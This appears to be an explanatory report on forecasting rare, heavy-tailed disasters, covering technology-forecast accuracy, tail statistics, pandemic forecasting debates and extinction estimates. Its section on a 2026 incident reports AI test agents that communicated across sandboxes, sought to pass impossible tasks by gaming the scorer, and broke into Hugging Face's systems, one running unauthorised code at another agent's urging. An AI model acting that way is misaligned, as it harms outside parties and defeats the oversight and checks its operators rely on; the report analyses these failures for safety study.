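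This argument assumes that losses become unlimited just beyond the threshold. But in Perrier's main example, a standard curve known as a fold, the size of the new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a small overshoot causes a small loss. Losses in that example follow a power law only if the random quantity already has a power-law tail.

The paper has no data, and nobody has shown that a real AI system follows its equations. A threshold still explains how a small change can have a sudden effect. But if the jump is always about the same size, it will produce a cluster of unusually large losses, more like dragon kings than a power law.

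### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task using software tools. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it had switched off some of its usual safeguards. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

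METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's design had assumed that none of the 719,400 possible pairs among the 1,200 agents could communicate.

The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents looked for ways to get a passing score without solving the tasks. They inferred from public documents that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how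 the scorer worked. OpenAI's own scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not help them.

The messages affected what individual agents did. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Other agents refused to take part.

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their original goals. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses in ways that reviewing each one separately would miss. This is close to Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. However, OpenAI has an interest in describing the event as rare.

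METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not verify the company's report. There were over a thousand long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The direct harm was therefore modest compared with the CrowdStrike outage.

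### Did ordinary flaws cause it?

Many security specialists think the incident needs no special explanation. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes several who blame human error and poor isolation. They object that a supposedly sealed test environment contained a service that could reach the internet. Breakthrough Journal, whose writers say they are not AI experts, adds that training had rewarded undetected cheating.

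*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that such language could also mislead the official investigations.

OpenAI's own timeline supports these critics. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test where agents were again using the shared service to communicate, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

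OpenAI also says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied the system to these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Both sides could agree that several ordinary flaws combined, so the incident is a good example of interacting faults. They differ over whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the result. The critics have the better case, because OpenAI had about six weeks of warnings, much as the reactor's manufacturer had warnings before Three Mile Island.

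The next incident may be harder to prevent. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented this incident, but argues that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Perrow's critics point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of these organisations, including the US Navy's aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system, and called them high-reliability organisations.

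These organisations train constantly, encourage staff to report their own mistakes and keep spare people and equipment ready. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings by reporting a danger on deck. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule that when a very severe alert arrives, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

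This research is good evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems don't have to fail often. It also counts against Perrow's view that an organisation can't combine strict procedures with local initiative. In terms of the cascade models, good management can lower both the number of initial faults and the chance that they spread.

A record without disasters doesn't show that the worst accidents are impossible, or even very unlikely. Suppose 50 plants each run for 20 years, or 1,000 plant-years in total, without a disaster. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as about one in 330 per plant per year. If losses are heavy-tailed, one disaster could outweigh all the accidents that good management had prevented.

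The researchers also chose organisations that already had good records. Most had generous funding and long experience with their equipment, which developers of a new technology may lack.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

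Sagan's example also shows why adding safety devices doesn't always make a system safer. Adding one component to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples of components. The alarm in Wisconsin and the software that caused the CrowdStrike outage were both safety devices. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) raises a similar concern about using AI agents to repair computer systems automatically. The agents might fix many small faults faster than people could, but they are extremely complex software that can interact with the systems they are supposed to repair.

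## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

Governments rely on forecasts to tell which technologies they will have to deal with, and when. Forecasters have often named the right technologies but have been poor at predicting when they would arrive. In the main studies of forecasts made more than ten years ahead, success rates range from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that spread comes from how researchers scored the forecasts. Costs are easier to predict, because many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady rate, but the plausible range still becomes wide within a decade. Nearly all the evidence concerns when a capability arrives, with much less on how widely people then use it and almost none on the harm it does.

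### Checking old forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as a hit if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a 1990 prediction that an event would happen in 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 per cent of these forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14 per cent of the longer ones.

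One member of that team then ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and the environment, taken from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could establish the outcomes of only 435. Under the same 30 per cent rule, 152 of these were hits, or 35 per cent. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 per cent.

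This time the horizon made little difference. The hit rate was 34 per cent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one, so similar hit rates don't mean that distant events were as easy to date as near ones.

Kott and Perconti used a more generous rule. They collected 81 forecasts of the military technology of 2020, made between 1991 and 2000, from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if a working system existed in any technologically advanced country by 2020, even as a tested prototype, and it lost no points if the system had arrived years early. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and removed the forecasters'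 caveats. Their list included both a forecast that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that aircraft would have no laser weapons. The 0.76 is an average across different forecasters, so it doesn't measure how accurate any one of them was.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate these forecasts, and it judged fewer than half of them good and timely.

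| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 in all | up to 10 | date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | date within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | working system by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
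| Albright | 100 | 33 | panel judged it good and timely | under 50% |

Kott and Perconti's result is more than five times the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, but the gap doesn't measure how much better military forecasters are, because the two sets of forecasts were judged differently. The military forecasts had to be right about whether a technology would exist by a deadline, while those in the other study had to be right about when it would appear. An army choosing what research to fund may need to know only whether a technology will exist by a certain date, but a regulator who must have rules ready in time needs to know when it will appear, and forecasts of timing have been much less accurate.

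### Experts, trends and guesses

Mullins also compared methods. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend were right 48 per cent of the time, computer models 38 per cent, scenarios 30 per cent and expert opinion 16 per cent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low figure reflects that report as much as experts in general. Accuracy also varied widely within a method. Among the trend-based reports, the hit rate was 20 per cent for a UN study of agriculture and 68 per cent for a NASA study of space.

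Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support the claim about experts. Only about a third of the events in the expert forecasts had a known date of occurrence, compared with two thirds in the numerical trend forecasts.

It is also unclear what a hit rate of 35 per cent should be compared with. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen at any point in a 59-year period. That is a strange assumption for a forecast of, say, a city's population. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study, but its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls this benchmark unconvincing.

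Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method beat guessing. That doesn't follow for expert opinion, which had a hit rate of 17 per cent in the sample used for the test. Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being any better. Trends, models and scenarios did beat guessing by a clear margin.

Mullins found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, as did Fye and colleagues. But timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, which was the case for 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's sample. Many of the remaining events had not happened at all, and forecasters had predicted them too soon, so the full record probably leans towards optimism.

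Some forecasts are too vague to score fairly. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean one vaccine against all of them or just that most people would get the usual vaccines. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90 per cent.

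Across the studies, information technology was easier to forecast than anything else. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for sensors, communications and computing, but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, and no more than about half in any other field. Fye and colleagues found a similar advantage for computers and robots. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

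### Extending a cost trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far such trends can be trusted using the cost histories of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they forecast costs after a past date using only the costs before it, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

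Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average yearly change so far. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error (its average squared size) is

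K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. On their own, they would make the typical error grow with the square root of time, so it would double between year 5 and year 20. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. An error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year, so the resulting forecast error grows in direct proportion to time. When m is 5, as in most of Farmer and Lafond's tests, the misjudged trend contributes four times as much to the variance after 20 years as the shocks do.

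The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. After they adjusted for this in the same way for every technology, the model matched the size of the errors well at almost all horizons.

They then applied it to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes. In 2013, panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Their fitted values give the following forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

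| Year | Years ahead | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 |
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 |

After ten years the top of the range is about 17 times the bottom. The direction of the cost change is much more certain than its size. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

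The model also helps to explain the poor record on dates. Suppose that in 2013 someone had used the trend to predict when solar panels would reach the price it implies for 2023. The model gives only about a one-in-three chance that the price would first reach that level within three years of the predicted date. For transistors, the chance is about 80 per cent. Their cost fell by almost 40 per cent a year, so a shock that would delay solar panels by several years would delay transistors by only a few months. These figures are close to Mullins's hit rate at ten years and to Albright's for computing. The match must be partly luck, since those studies covered other kinds of forecast, but it supports Albright's explanation.

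There are several reasons to expect less accuracy in general. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the test measures accuracy only for technologies already known to have improved. Even these tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted when the forecast looked more than about 11 years ahead.

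The method also needs a cost history, so it can't predict an invention. It can't predict when a trend will break either, although breaks in past data do widen the forecast range. Expert forecasts may still be worse. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

### The record on AI

Recent forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and runs forecasting tournaments, asked for the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in such tournaments, gave it 2.3 per cent on average, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now runs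 a regular panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median forecaster was substantially underestimating progress. (A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for AI systems.)

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might come to outperform people at nearly everything within a few years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than it had forecast, at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify.

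These results are compatible. The panel's median forecaster was fairly cautious and the scenario deliberately assumed fast progress, so actual progress could be faster than the forecaster expected but slower than in the scenario. The results also rest on different measures, and a system can do better than expected on a benchmark while affecting ordinary work less than expected.

Forecasts on the website Metaculus have also moved in both directions. In 2020 its users' median forecast put the first general AI system several decades away. By early 2025 the median date was about 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032. These revisions show how unstable the estimates are, but they don't show that any of the dates was wrong, because the event hasn't happened.

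Most of these forecasters were right about the direction and wrong about the speed. A mistake about speed matters more the further ahead one looks, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. If someone expects an ability to double every six months and it doubles every eight, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.4 after a year and 4 after four years. People also tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate growth that compounds. Both mistakes are hard to spot early on, when fast and slow trends still look much alike.

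### Arrival, use and harm

A forecast can be about a technology's arrival, use or effects, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to the others. Mullins illustrates the difference between arrival and use with flying cars. A prediction that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then did not.

Most of the evidence above concerns the arrival of technologies rather than their adoption. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted each technology, because that depends on wars and politics as well as engineering. They cite TechCast, a project whose experts forecast when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. According to TechCast's own checks, its forecasts for ten years ahead were off by an average of between one and three years. That is impressive, but experts apparently also judged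 whether each technology had reached 30 per cent, and nobody seems to have repeated the check independently.

Solar power shows how forecasts of use can fail even when forecasts of cost do well. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents a watt, well below the median of 27 cents that Farmer and Lafond's model gives for that year, but inside its range. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy, without an error range, and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of electricity and a smaller share of all energy, so that projection will miss by a wide margin. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, which Farmer and Lafond criticised as too slow, had solar panels reaching 16 per cent of electricity only in 2050. That now looks too low. The spread of panels depended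 on their price, but also on things such as power grids, storage and planning rules.

None of these studies scored forecasts of the harm a technology would do. The closest are Mullins's 24 forecasts about the environment, of which 30 per cent were hits. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their figure of 0.76 does not cover the military technologies that could kill the most people.

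The harm a technology causes is likely to be harder to forecast than its arrival or use, because harm depends on both and on how things go wrong. Ten years before the CrowdStrike outage, an analyst could reasonably have predicted that millions of computers would run the same security software. To predict the outage, the analyst would also have needed to foresee a missing value, a new rule and the decision to send the rule to every computer at once.

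All of these studies also start from lists of predictions, so they don't count the technologies that forecasters missed. A forecaster might name 100 technologies, be right about every one, and still have missed the one that mattered most. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, and say it is common in the field. They warn that a country could face a "catastrophic surprise" from a weapon it did not anticipate. To measure such failures, researchers would have to start with the technologies that mattered and count how many earlier forecasters had named. If harms are heavy-tailed, even a few missed technologies could do more harm than all those on the list.

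## What can a forecast say when the largest event dominates the total?

From a record of heavy-tailed losses, a forecaster can often estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and use that to estimate the rough odds of a loss above a given size. A single figure for the average loss, or for the size of the next disaster, is much less reliable. When the tail exponent alpha is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate. Researchers mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether skilled forecasts of individual events are still useful, and about how soon governments should act on poor data.

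### How slowly the average settles

With thin tails, the typical gap between a sample's average and the true average shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much data. For a power law with alpha between 1 and 2, the largest loss in the sample grows as n^(1/alpha). Dividing by n to get an average leaves an error that shrinks only as

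n^(−(1 − 1/alpha))

At an alpha of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data. At 1.13, roughly the value for a country where a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, halving the error takes more than 400 times as much.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) claim in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when alpha is about 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to gain as much reliability from averaging as 30 give under a bell curve. In his book, Taleb gives 10^11 for a similar case. The scaling rule above gives only about 2.6 million.

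The larger figures come from a method in Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018). He measures error by the average absolute distance from the true mean, because the variance, the usual measure, is infinite here. He also allows for small samples, where the error does not yet follow the scaling rule. A full calculation with this measure gives about 4 million observations, so the measure itself adds little to the number required.

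Most of the difference comes from a shortcut formula, n = 30^(1/(1 − kappa)), in which kappa is 0 for a bell curve and approaches 1 as the tail gets heavier. The long-run kappa for this case, 0.87, gives about 2 × 10^11 observations, and the kappa for the first two observations, about 0.9, gives a few times 10^14. The shortcut doesn't seem to follow from Taleb's definition of error. For one symmetric distribution with an alpha of 3, it gives 120 observations, whereas his exact formula for the error implies 44.

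The practical conclusion still holds after the correction. The longest list of nuclear accidents has 174 events, and nobody will ever have a record of 4 million. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo suggest treating any quantity with an alpha of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. This rule of thumb is cautious, because when alpha is above 2 the error eventually shrinks at the ordinary rate.

### Why a quiet record looks safe

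When losses are heavy-tailed, most of them are smaller than the mean. Taleb and colleagues illustrate this with a lognormal distribution in which 85 per cent of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13 per cent of the mean. Under a power law with an alpha of 1.13, 91 per cent of losses are below the mean.

Even the average of a large sample of losses will usually fall below the true mean. For alpha between 1 and 2, the chance of this approaches 1/alpha as the sample grows, which is 88 per cent when alpha is 1.13. A larger sample makes the shortfall smaller but not less likely. The errors still balance out over all possible samples because a few samples contain a huge loss and overshoot the mean by a long way.

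At this alpha, the worst 1 per cent of events contribute 59 per cent of the true average. A record of 100 events has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these events. When that happens, the record's average is typically about two fifths of the true average or less. An insurer that based its prices on such a record would probably make a profit for years and take the profit as proof that its prices were right.

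### The argument over pandemic forecasts

In March 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about COVID-19 "without reliable data". Three months later he, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Taleb and colleagues agreed that the forecasts had failed but thought the mistake was trying to predict a single number.

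Much of the failure comes from compound growth, which magnifies small errors in the growth rate, as it does in forecasts of AI progress. If cases double every four days but a forecaster assumes three, the forecast will be 32 times too high after 60 days. Taleb and colleagues show that the number of deaths can follow a power law even when growth rates have a fairly well-behaved distribution.

Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people and estimated that alpha was below 1. Ioannidis and colleagues called this selection bias because the sample left out tens of millions of outbreaks that, they argued, must have ended after a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues replied that anyone studying the tail leaves out small events deliberately. They also drew random sets of 30 pandemics from the 72 and found an alpha below 1 each time.

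The reply is right about the shape of the tail. Small outbreaks would matter for estimating whether a new infection will become a pandemic, but COVID-19 had already killed more than 1,000 people by February 2020. Of the pandemics that get that far, one in 1,000 would go on to kill more than a million people if alpha were 1, and one in 32 if alpha were 0.5. However, many old death counts are guesses, and resampling can't correct errors that run through the whole historical record.

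Ioannidis and colleagues had also calculated that, in most of the badly hit places they studied, the daily risk of dying from the virus for a person under 65 was about the same as the risk of dying while driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues objected that car accidents aren't contagious. A thousand extra deaths on the roads this week don't make road deaths next week more likely. Because infections spread, we can't infer much about the risk to a whole country from a low risk to each person.

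They also argued for early precaution over waiting for better data, because the decisive data come from the disaster itself. They added that if a warning prompts people to act, it shouldn't be marked wrong when the predicted harm doesn't occur. That is fair, but it makes such warnings very hard to test.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner recommended modelling whole distributions instead of point estimates. Taleb and colleagues accepted that lockdowns can do lasting damage, and described them as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers early. They also limited their argument for precaution to risks that multiply and threaten a whole system. The two sides still disagreed about the harms of the response. Ioannidis and colleagues wanted forecasters to consider extreme outcomes for lockdowns as well as for the disease, which is reasonable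 if the harms of both could be heavy-tailed.

### The odds of a disaster and its size

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters. Most of the questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a war would begin by a certain date. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argued that skill at such questions doesn't imply skill at predicting the size of gains and losses, and that forecasters with good records may even be worse at it.

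Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1 per cent chance of a loss above $1 billion. Multiplying the two gives $10 million, but the loss could be far more than $1 billion. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events above a threshold K as

K × P(X > K) + the sum of P(X > x) over every x above K

Under a power law with alpha above 1, the whole expression equals K × P(X > K) × alpha/(alpha − 1). The same correct forecast is then compatible with very different expected losses:

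| Alpha | Expected loss from events above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million |
| 1.5 | $30 million |
| 1.1 | $110 million |
| 1 or less | infinite, unless something caps the loss |

The odds and the expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If a new safety system cuts the chance of a loss above $1 billion from 2 to 1 per cent but lowers alpha from 3 to 1.1, the expected loss from such events rises from $30 million to $110 million. A forecaster who noticed only that the odds had halved would score well but mislead an insurer about the expected loss.

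Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered Taleb's criticisms in *False dichotomy alert*. They said that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, not to measure tails. In their view, better probabilities and greater awareness of systemic risk complement each other. They conceded that nobody knows how far training can improve judgements about rare, extreme events. They also asked how Taleb could justify costly precautions without implicitly judging probabilities.

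Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the idea that the two approaches are complementary, arguing that a small error in a probability can correspond to an infinite error in the size of the loss. In their model, the error is infinite only when the forecaster knows so little that the true probability might be almost zero. If a probability is wrong by a factor of two, the error in the corresponding loss is large but finite. It is a factor of 2^(1/alpha), which is about 1.9 at an alpha of 1.1 and 4 at an alpha of 0.5.

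They also doubted that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any practical decision, but they accepted that yes-or-no forecasts suit elections and sport. In the earlier paper on pandemics, Taleb and colleagues even accepted that forecasters can estimate the chance of exceeding a threshold when they can't forecast the average.

Taleb is right that a probability alone is not enough to determine the expected loss, but it does provide some information about it. In the formula above, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss if alpha stays the same. Forecasters could also help estimate alpha by giving probabilities for several thresholds. If they gave a 1 per cent chance of a loss above $1 billion and a 0.2 per cent chance of one above $10 billion, the implied alpha would be 0.7.

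Tournaments, however, can hardly check the smaller number. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 0.1 per cent to an event whose true chance is 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds an average of only 0.00008 to their score. Giving 50 per cent to an event whose true chance is 60 per cent adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. Tetlock's claim that the approaches complement each other is sound in principle, but a good tournament score is weak evidence of skill with the rare events that matter most here.

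### Estimating the tail

Statisticians have separate methods for rare events, called extreme value theory. These rest on a theorem that, for most common distributions, losses above a high enough threshold follow a single family of curves. If the tail is heavy, these curves approach a power law. An analyst can therefore ignore the small losses, fit a curve to the large ones and extend it to sizes nobody has seen yet. The Netherlands plans its sea defences this way, using modelled extremes as well as the highest floods on record.

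Suppose an industry has had ten accidents costing more than $10 million in 20 years. They cost 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 22, 29, 40, 67 and 280 million dollars. The analyst divides each loss by the $10 million threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each result and averages the logarithms. Alpha is 1 divided by this average, which is 1.0, so alpha is also 1.0. With only ten losses, the 95 per cent range for alpha runs from 0.48 to 1.71.

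Such accidents happen once every two years. Under a power law, a loss 100 times the threshold is 100^alpha times rarer than that. The estimates are then:

| Size of accident | Best estimate | If alpha is 0.48 | If alpha is 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | once in 20 years | once in 6 years | once in 100 years |
| Over $1 billion | once in 200 years | once in 18 years | once in 5,200 years |
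| Over $10 billion | once in 2,000 years | once in 55 years | once in 260,000 years |

The last row is close to useless as a forecast, but a regulator can see from it that the record doesn't rule out a $10 billion accident within a lifetime. A regulator couldn't see this from the average of the ten losses, which is about $51 million. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the accident rate is exactly one every two years and that the power law continues far beyond the largest loss on record.

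More data help considerably, because the error in alpha shrinks as n^(−1/2) even when the losses have no finite average. With 100 accidents at the same rate and the same best estimate of alpha, the range for a loss over $1 billion would narrow to about 85 to 515 years. This is the strongest part of Taleb's case, because it means alpha can be estimated in place of the average.

The method fails if the process producing the losses changes. Suppose the industry links its plants together and alpha falls from 1 to 0.7. A $10 billion accident should now happen about once in 250 years, but the estimate from the old record is still once in 2,000 years. Ten more accidents would probably not reveal the change, because 0.7 is well inside the original range for alpha. The nuclear record may contain such a change, because its tail became much heavier around 1980.

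Taleb and colleagues say that the tail of pandemic deaths stays the same as people learn more about a disease, but they warn in a footnote that growing global travel makes past intervals between pandemics a poor guide to current risk. These claims are not entirely consistent, and the footnote is more persuasive. Its warning also applies to any technology that spreads quickly or connects previously separate systems.

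### Scenarios for disasters without a record

Extreme value models are fitted to past losses, but the worst harms from AI haven't happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hypothetical disasters to supply the missing data. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

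The idea has a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate the losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI system to help plan a nerve agent attack on the New York subway.

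In the model, each scenario adds its yearly frequency multiplied by its average loss to the expected annual loss. If underwriters expected a $50 billion disaster once in 200 years, it would add $250 million a year. An analyst who relied on past events and had only a 20 per cent chance of thinking of this disaster would leave out $200 million of that on average. This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average, so it doesn't show that they would be.

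Separating the writers from the underwriters is the most useful part of the design. A frightening story can seem likely because it is vivid, and someone who didn't write it may find it easier to call it almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues admit that the method could make matters worse if the underwriters were also over-anxious, especially in the early rounds, when a single estimate carries a lot of weight. They also warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate the dangers they haven't imagined.

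The scenarios could be useful even if the numbers were poor. A detailed scenario shows where someone could have prevented the disaster, such as when the terrorist asks the AI system for help or tries to get into a laboratory. A government can add safeguards at those steps without knowing the exact odds.

The proposal is still only a theory. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked to estimate losses, not the chance of an attack, so the exercise is no evidence that underwriters can estimate frequencies. A car bomb on that exact corner at that exact time is practically impossible, so underwriters would need to estimate the chance of any attack of roughly that kind. That chance depends on how broadly they define the kind.

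The model also assumes that losses have a finite average, and it uses their variance to measure uncertainty. Most of the estimates for nuclear accidents and data breaches put alpha below 1, where neither the average nor the variance is finite unless something caps the loss. Underwriters could avoid this problem by giving odds for several sizes of loss instead of one average. For a disaster with no precedent, those odds would still depend on judgement.

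## How can anyone estimate the chance of human extinction?

Humanity's long survival is good evidence that the chance of extinction from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes is small, probably below one in 500 a century. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are too new for the same evidence to apply. Estimates for them rest mostly on judgement, and experts and skilled forecasters differ by a factor of about eight on the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. These estimates are good enough to show that the risk deserves attention, but much less useful for working out what a particular policy would achieve.

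### The missing base rate

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, but nobody can have recorded their own species' extinction. Extrapolating from smaller disasters is unreliable because the result depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If deaths in pandemics that kill more than 1,000 people follow a power law, the chance that such a pandemic kills all 8 billion of us is one in 8 million if the exponent, alpha, is 1, and one in 2,800 if it is 0.5.

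Both figures assume that the power law still holds for a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is doubtful. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave 80 million people.

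### Does survival count as evidence?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past frequencies of deadly disasters underestimate the danger, because people can look back only from a planet where no disaster killed everyone. Our survival so far may therefore make such disasters seem rarer than they are.

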